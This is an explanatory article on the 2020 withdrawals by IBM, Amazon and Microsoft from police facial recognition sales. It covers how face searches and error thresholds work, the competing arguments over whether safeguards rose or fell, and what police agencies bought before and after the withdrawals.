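# Did company withdrawals from police facial recognition lower or raise safeguards?

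## How police face searches work and which companies stopped selling them

Facial recognition software compares photographs of faces and scores how alike they are. American police use it mainly to identify unknown people, such as a man recorded by a shop's security camera. In June 2020, as protests spread after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM (8 June), Amazon (10 June) and Microsoft (11 June) announced that they would stop or suspend sales of the software to police. The remaining vendors kept selling it, including Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia, Cognitec, Rank One Computing and DataWorks Plus.

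People have argued ever since about whether the withdrawals left the public better protected. Police could still buy the software from other firms, so the answer depends on how those firms and the police then handled errors, privacy and the use of matches. Much of the argument is about how the search works and who controls each part of it.

### One search from start to finish

A search starts with a probe image, the picture of the person police want to identify, which may be a sharp portrait or a blurred still from a security camera. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the usual steps: the software detects a face, turns its features into a mathematical representation (a template), and compares that template with the templates of known faces. Each comparison produces a similarity score. Unlocking a phone by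 face takes one such comparison, but an investigator's search is one-to-many. The software compares the probe image with a gallery of photographs of people whose names are on file, such as booking photographs, and ranks the results.

Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, gives an example in his lecture slides of a search that returns eight gallery faces. The top one scores 3.142, the next 2.998, the third 1.626, and the rest fall to 0.016. These numbers mean little outside the system that produced them. A high score means the software measured the two faces as similar. It is not the probability that they belong to the same person, even when a company shows its scores as percentages, as Amazon does.

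An officer can look through all eight faces in that ranking, which is the normal practice in investigations, or the agency can set a threshold, a score below which the system reports no match. At a threshold of 3.0, only Grother's top face remains. The UK National Physical Laboratory's report on Cognitec's software (NPL, 2025) describes the same two settings: how many matches to return, and how similar a face must be to appear on the candidate list, the ranked set of faces that the officer sees.

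The officer can then pick one face or reject them all. Police policies generally treat a pick as an investigative lead that needs independent evidence before anyone acts on it. Similarly, the service terms of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, require a trained human to examine the identification evidence independently before anyone takes action that could affect a person's civil liberties. No software enforces this requirement, so officers get the same candidate list whether or not they follow it.

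### Two ways to be wrong

NIST separately measures how often a face search points to a stranger and how often it misses the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return a match above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the system to miss more of the people it should find.

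Suppose, using Grother's scores, that the camera still was poor and the right man is the second face, at 2.998. With a threshold of 3.0, the software would hide him and show a stranger as the only match. NIST (2019) reported a similar problem for at least 5% of images, where the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to tell true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

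NIST labels a search with the threshold set to zero "Investigation". A weak but correct match can then appear, as long as it ranks high enough to make the list. But every search returns a full list, so if the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery, the officer still gets a page of the closest lookalikes the gallery holds. At that setting the false positive rate is no longer informative, and protection against a wrong match depends almost entirely on the officer.

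Where police do use a threshold, the size of the gallery changes what it is worth. Most search algorithms, according to NIST, run a one-to-one comparison against each gallery photograph in turn, so a false positive occurs unless every one of those comparisons stays under the threshold. If *f* is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and *N* is the number of people in the gallery, then

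false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f* were one in ten million, to take an illustrative figure, about 10% of searches for someone not in a gallery of one million people would return a stranger, rising to about 70% with twelve million. The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, which is not true of real faces, such as those of brothers. NIST also cautions that a significant minority of algorithms search in some other way, and their error rates can be measured only in trials. Still, a threshold that works well for a county's booking photographs may work badly for a state's driving licences.

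The customer may set the threshold. Representative Jimmy Gomez (2020), a California Democrat, pressed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, on this in a letter. He wrote that Amazon recommended 95% but sold police a product they could run at its default of 80%.

### What "vendor" can mean

A police face search involves three parties. The algorithm supplier writes the software that produces the scores. The integrator packages that software for police, with an interface, links to databases and technical support. The agency typically owns the gallery and sets the rules for its officers. News reports call both suppliers and integrators "vendors", and one company can be both. Clearview AI does nearly everything itself, including collecting the photographs.

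After IBM stopped selling its own face recognition software, it still helped British police to search faces. Later in 2020 it signed a £7 million contract for a new national police database. According to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*, IBM was to supply the platform through which officers would search for matches, while the matching algorithm belonged to the existing Police National Database.

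### What the three companies announced

IBM announced its withdrawal in a letter from its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, to five Democratic members of Congress who had just introduced a police reform bill. Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter in full. Krishna wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and would not condone the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for mass surveillance or racial profiling. According to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), a company representative told reporters that IBM would no longer market, sell or update the products but would support existing clients as needed. The representative also said that IBM had reached the decision over a period of months and had already told its customers. George Floyd had died two weeks before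 the letter, so IBM had begun considering the decision before the protests.

Most of what Krishna asked of Congress concerned policing in general. He wanted more misconduct cases in federal courts, a federal registry of misconduct, and changes to qualified immunity, the doctrine that shields officers from suits for damages. On facial recognition he proposed only a "national dialogue" on whether and how police should use it, though he wrote that tests for bias in AI systems should be audited and reported. He did not define "general purpose", and he did not mention foreign police or systems that IBM might build around another firm's algorithm. These omissions mattered in 2023, when IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a platform that is to include face matching for law enforcement. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* quotes a spokesman who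 defended the contract as consistent with the 2020 commitment.

In 2020, Amazon stopped police use of the facial recognition in Rekognition, an image analysis service that customers rent through its cloud, for one year. *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* is two paragraphs long and does not mention the protests, as AWSInsider (2020) noted at the time. Amazon made exceptions for Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics, which use the technology to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. Marinus sells anti-trafficking tools to law enforcement, so Amazon's software could still reach police through Marinus. Amazon asked Congress for "stronger regulations" but did not say what they should require, and hoped that a year would be long enough to pass them.

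Gomez listed what the 102-word post left out: whether the pause covered federal agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whether it covered contracts already in force, whether Amazon would keep developing the software, and whether it would submit the software to NIST for testing before sales resumed. Reporters also asked Amazon about federal agencies and got no comment, according to VentureBeat's *Rep. Gomez demands answers from Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos on facial recognition* (2020).

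Amazon's service terms, which still include the pause it extended indefinitely in 2021, bar police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations but allow its use to find missing persons. In the preceding clause, AWS sets conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses the same feature in criminal investigations, and defines such an agency as a government body whose main job is to investigate, apprehend and prosecute. Amazon evidently expects some of its customers to be investigators who do not count as a police department. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement despite the pause, but Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon's executives maintain they have kept to it worldwide.

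Microsoft had the least to withdraw. Its president, Brad Smith, told the *Washington Post* in a live interview that the company did not sell facial recognition to US police departments and would not do so until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". He also warned, somewhat at odds with that promise, that if all the responsible companies ceded the market to those not prepared to take a stand, the result would not necessarily serve the national interest or the lives of Black Americans. *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) prints a long extract from the interview.

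Of the three companies, Microsoft had the clearest idea of the law it wanted. Smith pointed to a statute that Washington State had passed in March 2020, which requires suppliers to let others test their products and police to get a warrant before using the technology in an investigation, except in an emergency. But Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked Microsoft to stop backing state bills that would, in his view, legitimise and expand police face searches (quoted in Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

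Smith left the federal government out of the promise. When an interviewer asked him about federal law enforcement a week later, he said only that Microsoft had no such customers at the time and would not allow uses that put fundamental rights at risk. The question was relevant because, as FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition* describes, the ACLU had just released emails about Microsoft's efforts between 2017 and 2018 to sell its product to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had piloted it without buying it. The promise also left out police abroad. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* rules out any use "by or for" a police department in the United States, but its worldwide restriction on law enforcement is much narrower and applies to live identification through mobile cameras, such as those officers wear. The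 words "or for" close one gap that Amazon left, because they cover an integrator who builds a product on Microsoft's software and sells it to American police.

### Five safeguards, and the missing comparison

Whether safeguards rose or fell after June 2020 depends on the safeguard, and five need to be judged separately. Accuracy is how rarely a search names the wrong person or misses the right one. Demographic bias, which specialists call a demographic differential, is a gap in those error rates between groups defined by race, country of birth, sex or age. Outside testing means that someone other than the seller can measure the software's performance. In the United States the main venue is NIST's evaluation, which began in 2000 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) and has continued since 2023 as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Entry is voluntary, and Microsoft was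 the only one of the three withdrawing companies to have entered. Privacy concerns whose photographs are in the gallery, how they got there and how long they stay. Rules for using a match set out what an officer has to do between receiving the candidate list and making an arrest.

Software can become more accurate while the gallery fills with people who never agreed to be in it, so improving one safeguard does not necessarily improve the others. Different parties also control the safeguards. The algorithm supplier largely determines accuracy and bias, and decides whether to enter the NIST test. The agency usually decides who is in the gallery and what its officers must do, although a supplier can write conditions into the contract, as Amazon did. When a company leaves the market, its algorithm and contract terms go with it, but the gallery and the police manual remain.

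Comparing the years before and after June 2020 cannot by itself show what effect the withdrawals had, because other things changed too. Algorithms across the market were improving anyway, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* concludes from NIST's historical data. The law was also changing. Washington's statute came three months before the announcements, and the Congressional Research Service counts at least 18 states that have considered bills on police use in the past five years. Demand grew for new uses, such as scanning faces with a smartphone app, which immigration agents reportedly do. If error rates fell after 2020, they might have fallen just as far had IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stayed in the market.

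Nobody can observe what would have happened if the three companies had kept selling, and the question looks different for each. Microsoft had no sales to US police departments to give up, so its withdrawal could affect only sales it might have made later. IBM had been planning its exit for months and might have left quietly anyway. Amazon did have law enforcement customers. It told shareholders in 2022 that it had consulted those customers and civil society groups in early 2020, before the pause, and had tightened its legal terms to require agencies using Rekognition in criminal investigations to publicly disclose that use. If Amazon had kept selling to police, those terms would have bound its customers only to the extent that Amazon enforced them. Since July 2018, Gomez had been asking the company how it enforced its terms and, by his account, had never received an adequate answer.

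## Four answers to the question

Most people who commented on the withdrawals in June 2020 wanted Congress to act, and few trusted the companies' motives, but they disagreed about what the withdrawals would do. Some expected less careful sellers to take the companies' place, while civil liberties groups thought the companies had just made the case for a ban. Market analysts and rival vendors expected police to carry on much as before. Some campaigners rejected safeguards as the measure because they did not want police to have even a well-tested system.

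### Safeguards fell, because less careful sellers took over

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the best-known version of this argument long before George Floyd's death. In a December 2018 talk at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he warned of a "race to the bottom". Without regulation, he said, technology companies would have to choose between acting responsibly and gaining market share. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Facial Recognition* (2018), he also said that Microsoft had turned down deals out of concern for people's rights, and that he feared less thoughtful companies would "cause the market to tip".

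In Smith's argument, an agency that Microsoft refuses still wants to search faces, so it buys from a company that scrutinizes its customers less. That company gains revenue and a reputation with police, and other agencies come to expect its contract terms. In 2019, Microsoft said it had refused a California law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition on body-worn and car cameras, according to a later account by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The refusal protected Californians only if the agency did not buy the technology elsewhere. Smith's argument therefore applies to refusing single deals as much as to leaving the market, and his remedy was a law that would bind every seller.

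Smith set out what that law should require in *Facial recognition*, a Microsoft post published alongside the speech. Sellers would have to document the limits of their software in plain terms and let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias. A qualified person would have to review a match before any decision that affected someone's rights. Police would need a court order to track a particular person through public places by face, except in an emergency. Smith told the Brookings audience that the testing rule could start in one influential state, because a company that opened its software to testers there would in practice be opening it to everyone.

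In the June 2020 interview that Bekker transcribed, Smith applied the same argument to the withdrawals when he warned about ceding the market. Fortune (2020) called this "the obvious problem" with the withdrawals and pointed to China, where it thought concerns about privacy and profiling were faint. Smith wanted a federal law, and did not argue that Microsoft should sell in the meantime. He had made a similar case in July 2018, when he wrote that an agency doing something objectionable today might do something laudable tomorrow. C4ISRNET's *Microsoft wants the government to regulate facial recognition technology* quotes his conclusion that the principles belong in a law that "outlasts a single administration".

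Police representatives were more direct about switching suppliers. In the *Washington Examiner*'s *Big Tech scrapping facial recognition services for police*, Ed Hutchinson, president of the National Police Association, said the episode showed the "unreliability" of consumer brands that critics of the police could pressure. He recommended "reliable" partners such as Lumen and Vigilant. A supplier that is reliable in this sense may not be careful, and if police choose vendors because they will never walk away, those vendors have little leverage over a department that misuses the software. This did not worry Hutchinson much, because he regarded a face match as a lead, like a sketch artist's drawing or a Crime Stoppers tip.

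Bill Johnson, executive director of the National Association of Police Organizations, argued for staying. "If there's problems with it, fix the problem," he told the same newspaper. He thought the public would be patient with a company that was honest about misidentifying people of colour and was working on the problem. A company that stays also has customers to answer to, which gives it a reason to keep improving the product.

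Others focused on the effect on policing. Jacques (2020) reports in *Suspending police use of facial recognition technology could 'allow crime to flourish'* that Jason Sierra, sales director at Seven Technologies Group, argued that limits on police use would "only allow crime to flourish", though he also called for strict legal and ethical rules. In *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year*, Pisani and O'Brien (2020) quote Daniel Castro of the industry-backed Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who blamed the absence of national rules for keeping a valuable tool from investigators. Neither man claimed that the remaining vendors were less careful.

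Smith's argument depends on that claim, which is not obviously true. In his 2018 post he complained that companies varied in their willingness to be tested and that some academic studies had left out market leaders as a result. He named no companies, but Amazon had not submitted its software to NIST. In 2019 Amazon also publicly attacked the methods of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher whose studies had found racial and gender disparities in facial recognition software, as Pisani and O'Brien recount. NEC, which kept selling, had one of the most accurate algorithms in the NIST test, according to CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face*. Clearview also kept selling, with a database of 3 billion images scraped from the internet. A department that replaced Amazon with NEC would probably have had software with more outside testing, while one that switched to Clearview would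 have had weaker privacy safeguards.

### Safeguards rose, because the withdrawals conceded the harm

The ACLU had been asking the companies to stop for two years, and in January 2019 it led more than 80 civil rights groups in a joint appeal to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When the withdrawals came, it turned to lawmakers. In the ACLU statement on Amazon, Nicole Ozer welcomed that the company was "finally recognizing the dangers", but she wanted a blanket moratorium instead of a one-year pause. A day later, in the ACLU (2020) statement on Microsoft, its attorney Matt Cagle said lawmakers could no longer deny the threat "when even the makers of face recognition refuse to sell this surveillance technology".

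Technology companies had fought outright bans and asked for rules instead, so their refusal to sell undercut their own lobbying. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, wrote that IBM and Amazon had admitted the harm and that this should be "a red flag to lawmakers". He urged Congress, states and cities to use the "momentary reprieve" to ban government use permanently. In New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), Lauren Sarkesian of the think tank called the announcements a "wake-up call to policymakers" who were then considering police reform.

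Guariglia read more into the announcements than the companies had written. In 2019 IBM had released a set of diverse face photos, scraped from Flickr, to help train fairer software. Guariglia took IBM's exit to mean the company had recognized that better training data would not solve the problem. Krishna did not go that far in his letter. He asked for audited bias tests, which make little sense for a technology beyond repair. Amazon conceded nothing about bias in its short post. New America acknowledged this but argued that the pause amounted to an admission. A legislator could reasonably use it as one, whatever Amazon meant.

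Buolamwini was warier of the companies and more insistent on a law. She had tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found it least accurate for darker-skinned women. Microsoft and IBM responded by improving their systems, but she still told Consumer Reports that "we cannot rely on self-regulation" and repeated her call for a federal moratorium on all government use. Consumer Reports' *Big Tech Backs Away From Supplying Facial Recognition to Police* also quotes the organisation's director of privacy policy, Justin Brookman, who counted the withdrawals as a win but did not think public shaming was a long-term strategy.

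The withdrawals had an immediate effect on at least one police customer. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which had been the most open about using Rekognition, suspended its use of facial recognition indefinitely after Amazon's announcement. Smith's argument suggests it would have announced a new supplier instead.

But much of the legal progress came before the withdrawals. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley, Cambridge and Springfield had already banned government use, and California had blocked facial recognition on police body cameras. On the same day as IBM's letter, congressional Democrats introduced their police reform bill, which would have required a warrant to run face searches on body camera footage. The protests could have produced both the withdrawals and the laws that followed. Crediting the companies would require evidence that lawmakers acted because of them,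 or that they stopped some lobbying.

Campaigners also feared that the companies' influence would produce a bad law. Shortly before the announcements, Microsoft had backed a California bill that allowed police use with some restrictions, and the ACLU and its allies had defeated it. *Black Lives Matter could change facial recognition forever* (2020), a *Washington Post* column reprinted by The Nation Thailand, describes the dispute. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology told the columnist that such bills look strict but hardly regulate how police use the technology. Liz O'Sullivan of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project said Microsoft's promise to wait for a federal law felt like "a thinly veiled threat". She thought Washington State's law, which Microsoft had supported and a Microsoft employee had sponsored as a state senator, would be a bad model for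 Congress.

### Little changed, because the three companies were minor suppliers

Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CNN that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were innovators but "not very significant players in the product market". A 2019 Gartner report counted more than 80 vendors of face recognition or face verification worldwide. Ingelbrecht said the technology was the specialist firms' "bread and butter", so they had far more to lose by leaving.

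Clare Garvie of Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology reached the same view from public records. She had found only two US agencies that had used or tested Rekognition, and one of them, the Orlando police, had rejected it after a trial. She told Pisani and O'Brien that Amazon's decision was "an important symbolic step" but that Amazon was not a major player. Her centre had found that a quarter of state and local police departments already had access to facial recognition in 2016, the year Amazon introduced Rekognition. Federal agencies were no more dependent on the three companies. The Transportation Security Administration said it used none of their technology in its trials of traveller identification, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*.

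The vendors' statements suggest the same answer. Rustom Kanga, chief executive of the Australian company iOmniscient, doubted that taking technology away from police would solve anything, and called officers' brutality a "management issue". Sadi Vural of Ayonix, a Japanese firm, called police departments "good customers". NEC said that police should be able to use "thoroughly tested and validated" systems, and presented its software as a way to correct bias. Cognitec, a German company, said that police should use the technology only to generate leads. It also told CNN that it had stopped offering a product for identifying suspects in the field, although its website still listed the product. In June 2020, Clearview described its product as a tool for investigations after a crime, and its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, described it to senators in much the same way in his statement to the *AI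 Insight Forum* (2023).

Nobody had a good count of customers, but no plausible correction to the available figures would make Amazon a large supplier. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*, a summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, lists 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada for Clearview and 20 for NEC. Biometric Update, drawing on the same reporting, describes the 2,400 as active accounts, some of them free trials. CNN cites a *New York Times* investigation from earlier in 2020 that reported that more than 600 agencies had access to Clearview. The figure of 20 probably understates NEC's reach, because integrators such as DataWorks Plus also sell police software that uses NEC's algorithms. When the news site Vice polled facial recognition companies, most did not reply, and none of the few that did said they sold to American police.

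However, a count from June 2020 cannot show who would have won the business later. Amazon rented Rekognition through its cloud, and Smith had argued in 2018 that the cloud brought face recognition within reach of customers who could not afford their own computers. Many small police departments were in that position. If they had gone on to rent from Amazon, the withdrawal would have changed the market more in 2023 than in 2020. The low count also doesn't answer the ACLU, which cared about the example the companies set for Congress, not how many departments had to change supplier.

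### Safeguards are the wrong measure

Evan Greer, deputy director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, thought a more accurate system could be worse. She predicted that Amazon would use its one-year pause to improve its algorithms, "making it even more effective as an Orwellian surveillance tool", and then lobby for rules that would let it profit. In Fight for the Future's *Amazon and Microsoft facial recognition "moratorium" is a public relations stunt* (2020), she compared the technology to nuclear and biological weapons and asked Congress to ban it for all surveillance.

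The comparison with weapons is a stretch, but her point about accuracy is sound. Accuracy can keep an innocent person from being jailed over a false match, but it can also help police identify people who attended a protest. EFF made a similar argument about regulation in 2020, saying that government use would harm Black Americans, immigrants and homeless people even under strict rules. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restated EFF's position that the technology is too dangerous for police "whether it is fully accurate or not".

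Buolamwini, whose research had made error rates a public issue, shared part of this view. She told the *Post* columnist that governments and companies could use a working system in biased ways. The columnist's examples were cameras concentrated in minority neighbourhoods and searches aimed at immigrants or protesters. The columnist found no evidence that police had used facial recognition to arrest people protesting Floyd's death. But Albert Fox Cahn, executive director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, pointed out to Consumer Reports that most police departments had no duty to disclose such use, so the public would not know.

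A separate argument is that a company that thinks a product is wrong has a reason not to make it, even if a competitor will. Doctors who refuse to take part in executions reason this way, even if the execution goes ahead without them. Amazon employees who objected to Rekognition in 2018 wanted their company to stop selling a "flawed technology that reinforces existing bias", as one of them wrote in an anonymous article that Police Magazine quoted. Krishna likewise based IBM's exit on its values and made no prediction about what police would buy instead. Even Microsoft's 2018 principles include a promise not to deploy facial recognition where the company believes it would endanger democratic freedoms, with no exception for cases where a rival would step in. Smith evidently thought this promise was compatible with his worry about rivals.

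The 2019 appeal to Microsoft combined the two arguments. The letter, published by Human Rights Watch (2019), asked the company not to supply facial recognition to governments because a meaningful debate is impossible once the technology is "already spreading to government agencies". It cited the example of Google, which had said the month before that it would not sell a facial recognition surveillance product until the dangers were addressed. Refusing to sell was meant to leave time for that debate, and that would work only if enough sellers took part.

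None of this helps a person wrongly identified by another vendor's software. As long as police use face searches, that person is better off with an accurate algorithm and a careful officer, and Greer's argument gives no reason to think otherwise. One can believe both that IBM was right to leave and that the public was less safe afterwards.

### What each answer predicts

Six factual questions separate these positions. Their holders made few of the predictions below outright, and the rest follow from their arguments.

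| Question | Safeguards fell | Safeguards rose | Little changed | Wrong measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | The three had, or would soon have won, many police customers | May be small; their fame mattered more | Very small, with no sign of growth | Does not affect whether a company should refuse |
| Quality of the replacements | Less accurate or more biased than what they replaced | No firm prediction | The same products as before, improving at the usual pace | Better software makes surveillance more effective |
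| Access for testers | Worse, as sellers who resist testing gain ground | Better, if new laws require it | Unchanged; the same firms enter the NIST test | Tests cannot settle whether police should have the tool |
| Photo sources | Police turn to sellers with scraped photographs | Bans and limits shrink what police can search | Clearview grows for reasons unrelated to the withdrawals | Larger galleries are a harm even without errors |
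| Harm to people | More wrongful arrests, involving replacement products | Fewer, where new laws apply | Wrongful arrests involve vendors that police already used | Correct matches also cause harm |
| Legal effect | Congress sets no minimum standard | New bans, with lawmakers citing the withdrawals | Laws continue a trend from before June 2020 | Only a ban helps; a weak law may entrench police use |

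Market share matters most in choosing between the first and third columns. If only a handful of departments used the three companies' software, few needed a replacement, and switching cannot have lowered safeguards much. The quality of the replacements is harder to judge, because no common test compares Rekognition with NEC's or Idemia's software. NIST tested Microsoft's algorithms in 2018 and ranked them at or near the top, but Microsoft had no US police departments as customers.

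A wrongful arrest after June 2020 supports Smith's fear only if police were using a product that had replaced a withdrawn one. The first known American case does not meet that condition. According to CNN, it involved a Michigan state police system with two algorithms, one of them NEC's, and police made the arrest before any of the three companies had withdrawn.

The two sides would also judge the same law differently. A federal law that allowed police searches with outside testing and human review would set the minimum standard Smith had asked for since 2018. EFF and Fight for the Future would count it as a defeat, because they wanted police to stop using the technology altogether.

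## What police bought before and after the withdrawals

In June 2020, reporters and researchers could name only one American police agency that was running face searches on software from IBM, Amazon or Microsoft, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Amazon's Rekognition. Hundreds of agencies, perhaps thousands, had access to Clearview AI, and many others ran searches on state systems that specialist firms had built. The three companies' withdrawals therefore left very few police agencies needing a new supplier, though the companies might have won many more police customers by now if they had stayed.

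### Police customers in June 2020

Microsoft said it had no police department customers in the United States. IBM published no customer list. The Intercept reported in 2018 that IBM had used footage from New York police cameras to develop software that searched video for people by physical traits, including skin colour. The New York police said they had phased out IBM's video analysis in 2016.

Amazon's police customers are better documented, because the ACLU obtained emails about them. At least two agencies, Washington County and the Orlando police, had signed up, according to POLICE Magazine's *ACLU Demands Amazon Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tool to Law Enforcement* (2018). Orlando let its contract lapse in June 2018, as Tom's Hardware's *Orlando Suspends Amazon Rekognition Contract* recounts, then tried again and gave up in July 2019. Its police said old equipment and low bandwidth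 had kept them from testing images.

That left Washington County, though Amazon may have had other police users. An agency can open a cloud account without holding a tender, and the public learned of Washington County's arrangement only when the ACLU released the emails. When Amazon announced its pause, NPR reported that it was unclear how many agencies used the software (*Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology*, Michigan Public, 2020).

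Estimates of Clearview's reach range from the *New York Times*'s 600 agencies to the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2,400 accounts because they count different things. BuzzFeed News (2020) reported from Clearview's leaked records that people at more than 2,200 police departments, government agencies and companies in 27 countries had used the software. A later BuzzFeed News investigation listed 1,803 publicly funded American agencies whose employees had used or tested it before February 2020, including state healthcare bodies and the Air Force.

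A Clearview account might belong to a few curious detectives. Detectives in Norfolk, Virginia, started using Clearview without the mayor or most city leaders knowing, according to a *Virginian-Pilot* story republished by Government Technology. They liked it enough to ask the department to pay thousands of dollars a year for it, but the chief, Larry Boone, refused.

NEC's figure of 20 agencies, by contrast, probably leaves out most sales through integrators and is therefore too low. The *New York Times* reported in June 2020 that one integrator, DataWorks Plus, had supplied the Michigan State Police's system for $5.5 million, with algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. A local department can send its searches to a state system like that without signing its own contract.

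| Company | Police customers around June 2020 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0 | US police departments, by the company's account |
| IBM | None publicly named | No published list |
| Amazon | 1 | Agencies publicly confirmed as still using Rekognition |
| NEC | 20 | Agencies licensing from NEC, probably without most integrators' customers |
| Ayonix | 60 to 70 | Police contracts worldwide, only some of them American |
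| Clearview AI | 600 to 2,400 | From agencies with access to active accounts, trials included |

Idemia is missing from the table because nobody published a count for it, but its customers included the New York Police Department, the country's largest, according to *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*. Biometric Update noted at the time that the *Journal* also quoted a Georgetown researcher who said companies most people had never heard of held most of the police contracts.

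Federal agencies relied on outside suppliers too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers, a figure Pew Research Center later mistakenly gave as the number that had used facial recognition. GAO (2021) found that 20 of them owned or used the technology, and that of 14 agencies using it in criminal investigations, only one knew which outside systems its staff were using. Defense One's *20 Federal Agencies Used Face-Recognition Tech in 2019-20* (2021) reported that ten agencies used Clearview and that GAO had left sensitive details out of the public version of its report. The period GAO asked about ended in March 2020, so federal agencies were using Clearview before any of the three companies withdrew.

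Pew says there are no comprehensive data on local police use of facial recognition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, published in 2026, puts the share of US police departments using it at 10%. In 2016, Georgetown estimated that one in four state and local departments had access. The lower figure does not mean use has fallen, because a department can have access through a state system and never search it. Ten percent of the country's roughly 12,000 local police departments would be about 1,200, half the number of accounts the *Journal* attributed to Clearview alone. Some of those accounts belonged to sheriffs, state agencies or Canadians, but the gap also suggests that many were dormant or that the officers who held them never told their department.

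A share of departments is also a poor measure of the number of searches, because New York's department counts the same as a village department with four officers. The Federation of American Scientists credits facial recognition with 2,878 arrests in New York over the first five years the police there used it.

### What Washington County did without Rekognition

Washington County began using Rekognition in late 2017 to compare probe images with its own booking photographs. Deputies ran as many as 20 searches a day, according to Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018). Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*, which summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that more than 150 officers ran a little over 1,000 searches in 2018. That is about three a day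 in total, so 20 must have been a peak.

The *Post* also found that the sheriff's office set no confidence threshold, although Amazon was by then recommending 99% for police. Officers tried the software on artists' sketches and photographs of corpses. According to the *Post* article as reprinted in the Daily Herald, they did not have to mention a search in the arrest report, so nobody knew how many arrests had come from searches, though the office credited the software with dozens. The office had paid about $700 to upload its first large batch of photographs and was paying about $7 a month for all its searches.

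Amazon's terms and recommendations therefore protected people in Washington County only as far as deputies followed them. The sheriff's office used Rekognition loosely, and any comparison with a replacement has to start from that practice.

The Washington County Sheriff's Office stopped its face searches on 10 June 2020, the day of Amazon's announcement, and then rescinded the policy that governed them. The office gives Amazon's moratorium as the reason in its public list, *Policy Changes of Community Interest*. Police agencies in this history have rarely said that a company's withdrawal made them stop.

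The office does not seem to have bought a replacement. Its list, which runs to October 2024, contains no new facial recognition policy, though one could exist without being listed. A deputy could also still ask another agency to run a search. Replacements were on sale, and police in nearby Gresham had bought similar technology from a different company in April 2018, according to Willamette Week.

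Amazon's decision may not fully explain why the office stopped face searches, because the office was also restricting other practices. It had paused its automated number plate readers in January 2020, citing a legal review and community concerns. In June and July 2020 it tightened its rules on deadly force, and its jail stopped handing inmates who had served their time to immigration agents in a secure area of the building. Under that kind of pressure, the office might have dropped face searches anyway, or chosen not to look for another supplier once Amazon had given it a reason to stop.

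By late 2025 the office was using number plate readers again, supplied by the surveillance company Flock. Hoodline's *Washington County Sheriff Defends Flock Cameras Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) describes Sheriff Caprice Massey defending them to county commissioners. The cameras have no facial recognition. Over five years, the office therefore returned to one surveillance tool it had given up but, as far as is publicly known, not to the other. This one case, the only one documented, goes against the prediction that police who lose a careful supplier will turn to a careless one.

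### What police have bought since

Clearview's published contracts have grown from thousands of dollars to millions. Around the start of 2020, the New York State Police paid $15,000 for licences, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *New York State Police* entry. In September 2025, the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $9.2 million contract, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* found nearly $4 million of spending in procurement records, partly for investigating assaults on officers. Both figures probably describe the same contract, with $9.2 million as the ceiling and nearly $4 million as the amount committed so far.

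Customs and Border Protection (CBP) followed in February 2026 with a $225,000 contract for its intelligence division, after a 2025 pilot that FedScoop found in the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI projects. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, a running index of news about the company, also lists a renewed contract with an Army special forces command in February 2026 and a State Department plan that April to buy licences for police in Colombia. The Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using Clearview in 2026, months before it advertised for a facial recognition system. In December 2025, Dallas police were considering whether to extend their Clearview searches to trespassing and package theft.

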